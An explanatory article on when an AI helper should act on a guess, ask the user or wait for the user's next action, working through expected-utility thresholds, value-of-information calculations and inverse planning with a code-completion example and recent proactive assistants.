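# When an AI Helper Should Wait and Let the User's Own Action Show What They Want

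## The choice between acting, asking and waiting

An AI helper is software that works on a task alongside a person, for example by completing code, filling in a calendar or booking a trip. The helper often doesn't know exactly what the person wants. It can then act on its best guess, ask a question, or wait for the person's next move. The best choice for the person depends on how uncertain the helper is, how bad a mistake would be, and how much the person's next move is likely to reveal.

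Take a programmer who has just typed the first line of a new function:

```
def load_users(source):
```

The function will return a list of users, but the line doesn't show where the list comes from. `source` could be a file path or a database address. A helper built into the editor, such as a code completion product, can write the database version immediately, ask which of the two the programmer means, or show nothing for a few seconds until the programmer types the second line. If that line is `with open(source) as f:`, the programmer is almost certainly reading a file, and the helper can write the rest with little risk of error.

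Acting, asking and waiting each have a drawback. If the helper writes database code for a programmer who wanted to read a file, the programmer has to read the code, notice the mismatch and delete it, and a programmer in a hurry may not notice. If the helper asks, the programmer has to stop thinking about the function, answer the question and then return to it, even when the helper's guess would have been right. If the helper waits, the programmer loses time typing a line that the helper might have supplied.

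Waiting has an advantage here because the programmer writes the second line anyway, as part of the program, and it gives the helper evidence of what they want. Answering a question would be extra work that only informs the helper. Waiting still leaves the programmer to type a line that a helper could have written for them if it had guessed right at once. It also works only if the programmer carries on. Someone who has stopped after the first line because they cannot remember how to open a database connection will not type the second, and a helper that waits for it leaves them stuck.

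### The terms, with small numbers

*Initiative* means making the next move in a joint task, whether by acting, suggesting or asking. Asking counts because the user then has to respond. *Yielding* means leaving the next move to the user when the helper could make it, so a helper that has no idea how to continue is not yielding. *Intent* is the outcome the user wants from the current task, in this example a function that reads a file or one that queries a database. The helper cannot observe intent directly and has to infer it.

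The inference starts from a *prior probability*, which is how likely each intent is before the user's next action. If six in ten similar functions in the same project query a database, the prior is 60% for the database and 40% for the file. After the user's next action, the helper revises these figures to get the *posterior probability*.

Suppose the second line is `rows = []`, which creates an empty list to fill. Perhaps 30% of programmers writing the file version would begin this way, and 10% of those writing the database version. Multiplying each share by its prior gives 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 for the file and 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 for the database, so the posterior for the file is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 67%. The line `with open(source) as f:` would have been much stronger evidence for the file. If 50% of programmers writing the file version would type it, but only 1% of those writing the database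 version (someone who keeps the query in a file, say), the posterior for the file would be about 97%.

To choose an option, the helper needs the *expected utility* of each one, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. In this example, the value is the number of seconds the programmer saves compared with typing everything by hand. The body of the function has six lines and each takes five seconds to type, so writing the right version immediately saves 30 seconds. A wrong version takes 20 seconds to read and delete. The database version has a 60% chance of being right, so acting on that guess saves 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 seconds on average. Asking a question takes 8 seconds and then leads to the right version, so it saves 22 seconds. Waiting for the programmer to type one line uses 5 seconds, so it saves 25, provided that the line shows which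 version the programmer wants.

| Option | Seconds saved if the database is 60% likely | Seconds saved if it is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Write the database version now | 10 | 27.5 |
| Ask which version | 22 | 22 |
| Wait one line, then write the rest | 25 | 25 |

Waiting is the best choice in the first column but not in the second, where the guess is so likely to be right that even a short delay wastes time. The seconds are invented, and different figures would favor different choices. A question that took only 3 seconds would save a net 27 and would be better than waiting at 60%. The 25 seconds for waiting also assume the best case. After `rows = []`, the helper still has a one-in-three chance of being wrong about the file, it has lost five seconds of possible savings, and it faces the same choice again. If that happens at every line, the programmer ends up writing the whole function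 alone.

A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. For example, the helper's policy could be to write a version once its probability passes 90%, wait for another line otherwise, and ask if no version has passed 90% after two lines. The user has a policy too, though probably not a conscious one. The shares used above (30 in a hundred, 10 in a hundred) are guesses about the user's policy, since they describe what programmers with a given intent type next. If those guesses are wrong, the posterior will be wrong too.

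The last term is *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable something is. It is the sum, over all the possibilities, of each one's probability times the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that probability, and it is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The 60/40 split between database and file has an entropy of 0.97 bits, nearly that of a coin toss, while a 95/5 split has an entropy of 0.29 bits.

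The entropy of the user's next action, or how hard that action is to predict, matters most here. When the helper can predict the next line almost perfectly, it learns almost nothing by watching the user type it and might as well write the line itself. But an unpredictable action isn't always informative. The helper may be unable to guess whether the programmer will name a list `rows` or `users`, but seeing the name won't tell it where the data comes from. An action is worth waiting for when it is hard to predict and when different intents would lead to different actions.

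### Agents against direct manipulation

In the 1990s this question was part of a larger disagreement about what interfaces should be like. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated whether software should take the initiative at all at two conferences in 1997. The magazine *interactions* printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

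Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, every action is quick, small and reversible, and the result appears at once. He argued that users of such a system can predict what it will do, and that because they feel in control, they are willing to take responsibility for their decisions. He also doubted that software could anticipate what people would find interesting. One of his examples was a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. His group first took the odd yellow lines across the chart for a bug, but clicking on them revealed drug arrests, all from one county and one day. He said it would be hard to program an agent to foresee every pattern of that kind.

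Maes defended software agents, programs that learn a user's habits, keep running while the user does something else, and take the initiative. Letizia, an agent from her laboratory, watched which web pages a person read and looked ahead through the links on the current page for others the person might like. Maes argued that the Web was too large and changed too fast for anyone to lay it all out on a screen, and that most new users had no training. She also said that people with too much to do delegate, and that she would not fix her car's engine herself even if the car had a perfect interface for it.

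Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the debate format suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and insisted that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman replied that her closing slide might have been his own, and conceded "half a point" on software that adapts out of sight, as a car engine adjusts itself without changing how the pedal works. Maes attributed part of the remaining disagreement to their different users. His were mostly professionals with well-ordered data, while hers were people who spent a few hours a week on the Web. That seems right, and it suggests that neither position holds for every task. A pure direct-manipulation editor would always wait for the user after `def load_users(source):`, even when the database is 95% likely. An agent of Maes's kind would sometimes act, but in the debate they said little about how sure it should be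 first.

In her introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, Marti Hearst recalled the debates and suggested *mixed initiative* as a more productive framing, in which each party, human or computer, "contributes what it is best suited at the most appropriate time". This definition is loose because it depends on what counts as the appropriate time.

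Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research defined this choice more precisely in 1999. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, he wrote that interface agents guessed badly at what users wanted, acted at the wrong moment and took too little account of the benefits and drawbacks of acting. His test system, LookOut, ran on top of the Outlook email program. It estimated from the text of an opened message how likely the user was to want to schedule something, then waited, asked or went ahead with the calendar entry, whichever had the highest expected utility. Waiting was therefore one of the options the system compared, unlike in a conventional program, which waits by default until someone presses a button.

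Horvitz also allowed for partial help. When LookOut could not work out a meeting's day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. He described this as a preference for "doing less" but getting it right. In the `load_users` case, the helper might write only what both versions share, perhaps a line of documentation saying the function returns a list of users, and leave the choice of source open.

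### Assistants that act unprompted

With chatbots, the question was easy to ignore for a while because the user always acted first. That began to change in September 2025, when OpenAI released a preview of ChatGPT Pulse to Pro subscribers. Pulse did research on its own and opened conversations with the results, drawing on the user's chats and, if the user connected them, email and calendar, as Axios reported in *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025). Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* raised the concern of how often anyone wants a language model to contact them unprompted.

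A year later such assistants were mass products. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent makes suggestions unprompted, keeps working after the user closes the app, and can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. According to internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, within weeks more than 3 million people were prompting Muse at least once a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way each week, so a sizeable group was using it in a given week without prompting it.

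OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser. Keverenge (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out* that a Dot can monitor ongoing work and either suggest the next step or complete it. Among individual subscribers, only those on the Pro plan had access at first. On 2 December, the company extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) attributed this to efficiency gains.

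An assistant that only waits is of little use to someone who does not know what it can do. Many people are unsure what to ask of an assistant that can do almost anything, and Siegler (2026), in *The AI Assistant Wars*, thinks that proactive suggestions help them get started.

Both companies limit the initiative mainly by how sensitive an action is. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. But Meta does not want it to ask about everything. Executives told Axios, for *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex, which can undermine safety. Each needless question therefore makes the answer to the next one less reliable, an effect not included in the table's seconds. Users can also adjust how proactive Muse is, as TechRepublic noted in *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run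 Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, and so set part of its policy themselves.

Requiring approval for sensitive actions lets the user stop an unwanted email, but it does not resolve uncertainty about what the user wants. The helper can still spend an hour in the background on the wrong version of a plan without taking any step sensitive enough to require approval.

Waiting can be less useful for an agent that runs while its user is elsewhere. The second line of `load_users` arrives within seconds and bears directly on the open question. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user may do nothing for hours, and their next action will probably have no connection with the television.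 The Dot would learn almost nothing by waiting, and the user might lose the refund, so asking is the better choice here.

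## How to calculate whether waiting is worth it

Horvitz worked out his rule for a helper that can offer a single service, such as opening the user's calendar. The user either has the goal that the service would help with, written G, or does not, written ¬G. The helper either acts, A, or does not act, ¬A. That makes four possible outcomes, and each gets a utility between 0 and 1. The figures here are invented, for a user who is reading an email:

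| | User wants the calendar (G) | User does not want it (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Helper opens it (A) | u(A,G) = 1.0 | u(A,¬G) = 0.4 |
| Helper does nothing (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.8 |

If the user wants the calendar and the helper does nothing, the user has to find the right week by hand. If the calendar opens over an email that isn't about a meeting, the user has to close it and find their place again.

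Let p be the probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence so far. The expected utility of each option is then a straight line in p:

```
EU(act)     = p × u(A,G)  + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)  = 0.4 + 0.6p
EU(not act) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G) = 0.8 − 0.4p
```

The line for acting rises as p grows, and the line for not acting falls. They cross at p = 0.4, where both options are worth 0.64. Horvitz called this the threshold probability, p*. The helper should act when p is above p* and leave the user alone when p is below it.

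For any other set of utilities, setting the two expressions equal gives p*, which depends on two differences. Acting when the user wants the service brings a benefit B = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), which is 0.6 here. Acting when the user doesn't want it does harm C = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), which is 0.4. Then p* = C / (B + C). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the helper needs to be 90% sure, and if the harm is close to zero, it can act on a weak guess. In lecture slides on proactive help, Mutlu gives Gmail's grey text suggestions as an example of low harm. A wrong suggestion does almost no harm because the user just keeps typing, so the threshold is very low.

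The utilities change with the user's situation, and so does the threshold. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm the more deeply the user is concentrating on something else. If concentration lowers u(A,¬G) from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Hurry lowers the threshold, because a rushed user loses more when the helper fails to provide something they want. If u(¬A,G) falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.33. A large screen can also lower the threshold, since an unwanted calendar may cover nothing important.

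Asking adds a third line. Horvitz wrote D for dialogue and noted that a question usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one. Suppose u(D,G) = 0.8 and u(D,¬G) = 0.7, so that asking is worth 0.7 + 0.1p. This line crosses the one for not acting at p = 0.2 and the one for acting at p = 0.6. The helper should do nothing below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.6, and act above 0.6. The old threshold of 0.4 no longer matters, because at that point asking is worth 0.74 and the other two options are each worth 0.64. If asking were worth over 0.1 less at every p and everything else stayed the same, the helper would never ask.

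The same picture works for any number of options, as Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey that treats proactive help as one decision problem. Each option has its own line, and the best choice at any p is the option whose line is highest there. Tang, Cao and colleagues also warn against using a fixed threshold on the probability of need alone. Two situations with the same p can call for different choices if, in one of them, the helper has only a poor draft to offer or the action it would take is riskier.

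*PRISM*, a 2026 system, still uses a gate of this general kind to decide by expected utility whether an agent should speak up. On ProactiveBench, a test of unprompted help, it reduced false alarms by 22.78% compared with strong alternatives. It also raised the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed chances to help, by 20.14%.

### How LookOut applied the rule

LookOut needed a value of p for every email the user opened. Horvitz's team trained a text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling and half not. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. After that, LookOut kept learning from users' ordinary work. If a user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as a new training example of a relevant email.

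The utilities came with default values, but users could set their own. They could also directly set the two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. Setting thresholds is probably easier for most people, although each threshold implies a ratio of harm to benefit.

In one mode, an animated character asked aloud whether the user wanted an appointment. A busy user could ignore the question, and after a while the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It stayed longer when the estimated probability that the user wanted an appointment was high, or when the microphone picked up a "hmmm" or an "uh" that suggested the user was thinking.

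The team also studied when to make the offer. They recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves. An S-shaped curve described how this time varied with message length better than a straight line did. The time changed little among short messages, rose steeply for medium-length ones and levelled off for long ones. A plot for one user covers messages of up to about 2,500 bytes and delays of up to ten seconds. By default, LookOut used a timing model built from these studies to decide how long to wait before making its offer, and it could also learn a separate model for each user.

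This delay gave people time to finish reading, but LookOut's calculation did not account for anything the helper might learn in the meantime. The four-outcome table gives doing nothing a fixed utility, as though the helper could never act later. Horvitz's later work on alerts included delay in the calculation. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes that work as weighing how critical a message is, how long it would otherwise be delayed, where the user's attention is and how disruptive an interruption would be.

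In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) identified another gap. LookOut's calculation of whether to ask assumed a prompt reply, even though its character could handle being ignored. They showed that when each minute without an answer makes the outcome worse, the best option can change even if the probability of the goal stays the same.

### What the user's next action adds

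A helper that does nothing now can still act a moment later, when it knows more. Tang and colleagues therefore define the value of staying silent as what the helper can expect to achieve from then on, including by stepping in later. The helper should speak only if its best option now is worth more than staying silent. Some recent systems make a simpler version of this comparison. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026), for instance, describes a shop assistant that predicts what will happen if it holds back and compares that with the predicted results of asking, informing or recommending.

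The *value of observing* is how much the helper's later choice improves, on average, from seeing the user's next action first. The method comes from the theory of the value of information, which Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, trace to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a plain version for deciding whether to ask a question. Replacing the answer with the user's next action turns it into a rule for waiting:

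```
value now            = expected utility of the best option at present
value after watching = sum over possible next actions of
                       P(action) × expected utility of the best option after it
value of observing   = value after watching − value now
```

Waiting one step beats acting immediately when the value of observing is greater than the cost of the delay.

In the `load_users` example, the helper thinks the database version is 60% likely and the file version 40% likely. This time, a right guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. Asking a question subtracts 0.4 from the score and always gets a true answer. Waiting for one more line subtracts 0.1, and whichever version the programmer wants, that line points to it with probability 0.9.

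Writing the database version now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Asking is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. For waiting, the helper has to consider both things it might see:

| The next line points to | Probability of seeing this | Posterior for that version | Value of writing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the database | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.58 = 0.93 | 0.86 |
| a file | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 | 0.36 / 0.42 = 0.86 | 0.71 |

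The average is 0.58 × 0.86 + 0.42 × 0.71 = 0.8, so the value of observing is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After subtracting 0.1 for the delay, waiting is worth 0.7, which is slightly better than the other two options.

The result depends heavily on q, the probability that the next line points to the user's actual intent, which was 0.9 above. If the helper follows whatever the line suggests, waiting is worth 2q − 1.1. At q = 0.85 this equals 0.6, the value of asking, and below that asking is better. At q = 0.65 it equals 0.2, so waiting is no better than guessing. Once q drops to 0.6, observing is worth nothing, because evidence for a file is then too weak to outweigh the prior and the helper might as well write the database version whatever it sees.

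The helper could also wait for a second line, but in this example it shouldn't. If the first line points to the database, the database stays more likely even if the second points to a file, so waiting again couldn't change the choice. If the first line points to a file, a second line would raise the expected value from 0.71 to 0.8, a gain smaller than the 0.1 lost by waiting. If the helper can also ask after seeing an unconvincing line, waiting first remains the best plan down to a q of about 0.84 instead of 0.85. Longer plans of this kind need the methods in "What a helper gains by letting the human go first".

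Apart from the delay itself, seeing more before choosing cannot make the helper worse off on average, because it can always ignore what it learned and do what it would have done anyway. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for questions, building on Howard's result. The proof assumes that the helper has the same options before and after it learns more, and that its probabilities are correct. If programmers who want the file version often start with a line that the helper associates with databases, watching them will make its guesses worse.

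### What favors waiting

Sometimes a person's actions don't reveal what they will want next, however long a helper watches. *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (2023) describes a household robot that learns people's routines so that it can fetch things before they are needed. Often there was no visible cue beforehand to whether someone would have cereal, oatmeal or fruit for breakfast. A prediction model could then do no better than chance, even with complete observations of the person's earlier actions, so the robot asks. In the terms of the example, q is far too low for waiting to be worth it. *Vision* (2026) suggests that future assistants should therefore estimate how uncertain they are, what they don't know, and whether further interaction is likely to resolve it.

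The loss from waiting also has to be small. With q at 0.9, waiting for one line is better than asking if the loss is below 0.2, and better than guessing if it is below 0.6. Assuming a fixed loss per line is a simplification, because help rarely becomes less useful at a steady rate. *FLUID* (2026), which evaluates guidance for people in the middle of a task, gives each piece of help a window that opens when the user finishes speaking or first shows a sign of needing help, and closes when the help is no longer useful. The score varies with the exact moment within the window. Waiting near the start of a long window may lose very little, but one more step near the end could make the help worthless.

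The worse a mistake would be, the stronger the case for waiting over acting on a guess, and if it would be bad enough, asking outright is better still. Suppose the loss from a wrong version is L instead of 1, perhaps because the programmer is likely to miss the error. Acting now is then worth 0.6 − 0.4L and waiting is worth 0.8 − 0.1L, so waiting's advantage grows by 0.3 for every unit added to L. Asking is still worth 0.6, since a true answer rules out a mistake. Once L passes 2, asking is better than waiting and then acting on a line that points to the wrong version one time in ten. If the helper can still ask after seeing the line, asking first becomes better only once L passes 2.3.

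When mistakes are easy to correct, acting first can be better than waiting or asking. Suppose the programmer can swap a wrong version for the right one with a keystroke, for a total loss of 0.25. Writing the database version now is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. Waiting also improves, because a wrong guess after the next line is just as easy to fix, but it is worth slightly less, at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.875. Asking is still worth 0.6. The helper also learns from the correction what the programmer wanted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a helper, REVOIR, that takes this into account, and tested it on ambiguous questions with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user could correct a bad answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections. Every other method in that comparison needed more. The experimenters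 set the penalties themselves, so the experiment shows that such a helper can adapt to easy corrections, but not how easy real users find them.

### When the next move comes too late

Waiting does more harm when a decision is urgent. Scerri and colleagues studied this with Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. When a user was running late for a meeting, their assistant had to decide whether to ask them about it, reschedule or keep waiting while the other attendees sat there. In one version of the model, the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so a long delay is much worse than a short one. The researchers had the assistant plan a sequence of steps in advance. It might ask the user and, if no reply came, tell the others that the meeting would start late, then make the decision itself.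 Announcing a delay gives the assistant more time and causes a known amount of disruption. A plain choice between acting, asking and waiting doesn't include this option.

Delay also does harm when the helper keeps working on a guess in the meantime. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied agents on tasks that took hundreds of steps and varied when the agents received missing information. Clarifying the goal lost almost all its value after the first 10% of the work. The share of tasks with at least one success in three attempts fell from 0.78 to the level reached without clarification. Supplying missing input data still helped until about halfway through. After the midpoint, clarification of any kind left the agents worse off than if they had never asked. A helper that is unsure of the goal should therefore settle the question early or stop working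 until it knows.

If the user is about to do something irreversible, waiting for the next action can be the worst choice. Suppose a programmer has typed a command to delete every user record but hasn't yet pressed Enter, and the helper estimates a 5% chance that the programmer has mistaken the live database for the test copy. If losing the live records counts as a harm of 100 and a warning as a harm of 1, staying silent has an expected harm of 5, five times that of warning. The next keystroke would be excellent evidence of what the programmer intends, but if it is Enter, the helper can no longer prevent the loss. This breaks the condition that the helper's options stay the same while it waits.

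In the last case, the user is also waiting. The calculation for `load_users` assumed that another line would come. Let r be the probability that it does, and suppose that a helper waiting for a line that never arrives gains nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.8r − 0.1, which is less than the 0.6 for asking if the chance that the programmer is stuck is more than one in eight. A time limit helps a great deal. If the helper waits for the usual delay and asks only if the line has not arrived, the plan is worth 0.5 + 0.2r, which beats asking immediately as long as the programmer is more likely than not to continue. The helper is then using the silence as evidence, as in Mutlu's example of the Apple Watch, which gives someone who has fallen 60 seconds to show that they are unhurt before it calls the emergency number.

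Horvitz's recent work examines a helper that waited too much. In *Great! The Next Step Is*, Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026) used recordings of people doing physical tasks, such as making a notebook with a binding machine, while a mixed-reality headset guided them. The system would not move on until the person said something like "I'm done, what's next?" People who had finished a step correctly were sometimes unsure and asked, and sometimes they undid work that was already right. The team tested whether current models could tell from the recordings when a step was complete. Results varied widely between models and prompts, none was clearly best, and the team concluded that models needed to improve much more before trials with users would be worthwhile. An instruction that comes too early can cause confusion and errors, so a helper that misjudges the moment might be no better than one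 that always waits.

### The missing price of an interruption

Every result above depends on invented figures for how much a question or an unwanted action burdens the user. The evidence suggests that the real burden varies enormously. *When2Talk* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that interruptions in the middle of an activity can cause more delay, errors, annoyance and anxiety than interruptions between tasks. For programmers, *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes after an on-screen interruption during a bug fix, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. If that applied to a question about `load_users`, which could save at most 30 seconds of typing, the helper should never ask it. But a question may be less disruptive when the user has nothing to do. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026)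 makes this point about the short waits while an agent is running.

*When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An's 2026 survey of intervention timing for always-on assistants, is organized around the rule that an assistant should intervene only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. An finds two bodies of research that hardly cite each other. Researchers from 1999 to 2017 modeled the cost of interruption rigorously but had no assistant capable of doing much. Researchers from 2024 to 2026 have capable assistants but have rediscovered the cost only in pieces, such as a penalty for false alarms, a measure of mental load or a penalty for computing time. According to An, the main gap in the field is that no study combines the rigorous cost models with capable assistants.

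Mobile health apps offer a possible model. Their designers can randomize whether the app sends a prompt at a given moment and measure the effect on a validated outcome to learn when prompts help. General assistants have no equivalent outcome, and An concludes that there is no shared, validated reward for training them to time their interventions well. The survey proposes a benchmark with an explicit penalty for interrupting, and an automatic trial on 131.5 hours of seeded labels showed that its scores can distinguish between policies. This supports the scoring method but doesn't establish that the penalty matches how much an interruption burdens a person.

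Existing tests have often avoided the problem by setting one correct moment for each intervention. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) instead compares an assistant's timing in group chats with participants' judgments. This shows which moments people prefer, but not how much they would give up to avoid a bad one.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measure part of the effort that an agent's questions demand from the user. They count one unit for each question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if the agent could have found the answer itself or didn't need it. A language model assigns these scores. To check them, the researchers showed people pairs of conversations with the same number of questions and asked which had taken more effort. Leaving out ties, people agreed with the measure 75% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The measure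 therefore captures differences in effort that counting questions misses, but it covers only the wording and usefulness of a question, not what the user was doing when it arrived. To decide whether a question is worth asking, a helper also has to know how much task success the user would give up to avoid one unit of effort. Zhang and colleagues use three points out of 100 as an illustration and leave the true figure open, because it differs from user to user.

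## Reading intent from what the user does

The calculations so far assumed we already knew how likely a programmer with a given goal is to type a given line. The usual way to work this out is *inverse planning*. While planning looks for actions that serve a goal, inverse planning works back from the actions to the goal, assuming that people mostly do things that help them get what they want.

The usual model makes "mostly" precise with an exponential formula:

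```
P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action for that goal)
                   divided by the sum of the same expression
                   over all the actions the user could have taken
```

The value measures how well the action serves the goal, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is high they almost always choose the best action. Researchers call such a person "Boltzmann-rational", after a formula of the same form in physics. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the formula by imagining someone who settles for a good enough option, which on average falls short of the best by a certain amount. The exponential formula describes that person while assuming as little else as possible, and a larger shortfall means a lower β.

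The helper then puts these probabilities into Bayes' rule, the calculation that gave the posteriors in the earlier examples.

### What one line reveals

Take a simplified version of `load_users` in which the programmer has only three possible next lines. They can type `import csv`, which loads Python's tools for reading tables stored as text files, or `import sqlite3`, which loads tools for a common kind of database, or a line of documentation. Suppose the import that fits the goal has a value of 2.2, the documentation 2.3 and the wrong import 0. With β = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

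| Next line | If they want a file | If they want the database | Posterior for the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `import csv` | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| `import sqlite3` | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| documentation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The prior probability of the file is still 0.4. After `import csv`, the helper compares 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 for the file with 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for the database, so the file's probability rises to 0.18 / 0.21, or about 0.86. The documentation line is equally likely under both goals, so it would leave the file's probability at 0.4.

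That uninformative line makes waiting much less attractive. Under the scoring in the previous section (1 for a right version, −1 for a wrong one, 0.4 off for a question and 0.1 off for a line's delay), waiting for one line and then acting on the best guess is worth 0.4, while asking immediately is worth 0.6. Waiting and then asking only if the line is documentation is also worth 0.6, so the helper gains nothing by waiting.

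But the helper could write the documentation itself, which is the kind of partial help Horvitz favored. The programmer would then choose only between the two imports, picking the right one with probability 0.9, and waiting would be worth 0.7. A helper can sometimes do the work that all the goals share, so that the only next actions left are ones that differ from goal to goal and are therefore worth waiting for.

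### What happens when β is wrong

In this example, `import csv` is exp(2.2β) times as likely under the file goal as under the database goal, or about 9 times at β = 1 and 735 times at β = 3. Suppose the programmer's true β is 1 but the helper assumes 3. After `import csv`, the helper will assign a 99.8% probability to the file goal, although it will be wrong about one time in seven. It will then write the file version even where a mistake would do serious harm. If it instead assumes a β of 0.25, it will assign the file goal a probability of only 54%, and it will probably ask about something the programmer has already made fairly clear.

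Overestimating the user's rationality (β) is usually worse than underestimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports experiments in which having the right β mattered more when the default was too high than when it was too low.

Some errors have nothing to do with the size of β. The formula treats each poor choice as a random slip, whereas people have habits. A programmer who starts every file by pasting in the same ten imports, including `csv`, will mislead the helper every time. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who sees only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward, missing a better one farther away. A helper that assumes the exponential model concludes that the two rewards are about equally good, though it could allow for the short sight if its model included it. Across the simulations, using the wrong model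 of the person did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) offers a model that allows for systematic mistakes and adapts to a person over a short episode. The model predicted people's behavior better than the plain formula did. It's less clear how accurate a model has to be. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) proved that tiny, carefully constructed biases in behavior can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred goal. They also identified conditions they consider reasonable under which the error in the inferred goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. If those conditions hold, a somewhat better model of the user gives somewhat better guesses. An editor can also check its model once a function is finished. The finished function usually shows which version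 the programmer wanted, so the editor can measure how well its model would have predicted the lines.

### Corrections, silence and the state of things

Typing a new line is only one kind of evidence. Jeon and co-authors showed that many other kinds fit the same formula if the helper can work out what else the person could have done and what would have happened in each case.

Their clearest example is a person switching off a robot. The person can press the button, which keeps the robot where it is, or do nothing, which lets it carry on along its path. If the person presses the button, the robot can conclude that stopping was probably better than what it was about to do, and avoid similar paths in future.

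A user's inaction is also evidence of what they want. Suppose the helper starts writing the database version while the programmer watches, able to stop it with the Escape key. Stopping the helper has a value of 0, and letting it continue has a value of 2 if the programmer wants the database and −2 if they want a file. With β = 1, a programmer who wants the database lets the helper continue 88% of the time, and one who wants a file does so 12% of the time. If the programmer doesn't press Escape, the probability that they want the database rises from 60% to 92%.

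This assumes that the programmer is looking at the screen. If there's an even chance that they have gone to get coffee, the same silence raises the probability of the database only to 72%. Jeon and colleagues call a wrong set of options a major concern for all methods of this kind. The problem seems especially likely with silence, because the helper often can't tell whether the person knew they had a choice.

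Corrections give more detail. When someone pushes a robot's arm aside, the robot can compare the resulting path with the paths that other pushes would have produced. In the editor, suppose the helper writes code to read a comma-separated file, and the programmer changes the comma to a tab. The edit shows which separator they want. They also left the other lines alone, which is weaker evidence that those lines are right.

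A helper can use the state in which people leave things as evidence of what they want, without waiting. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. A file called `users.csv` in the same folder would be similar evidence about `load_users`. But the helper should not count such evidence twice. The 60% prior came from other functions in the project, so those functions can't raise it again.

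People also reveal something about what they want by how they choose to respond. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot's path through a grid with patches of lava or switch the robot off. When every possible correction led through lava, the person tended to switch the robot off. A robot that considered the rejected alternative learned more about how bad lava was and had lower *regret*, meaning it lost less reward compared with the best possible choices. The advantage disappeared when the simulated person chose between the two responses at random.

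The same researchers compared kinds of feedback at different stages of learning. In the environments they tested, watching a demonstration was best at first, when the robot knew little, and asking the person to compare two options became best later, for fine-tuning. This suggests that a helper with no idea what the user wants should watch first and save its questions until it has a few candidates left. The simulations left out delay and annoyance, so the result only concerns how much each kind of feedback reveals about what the person wants.

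### Combining actions with words

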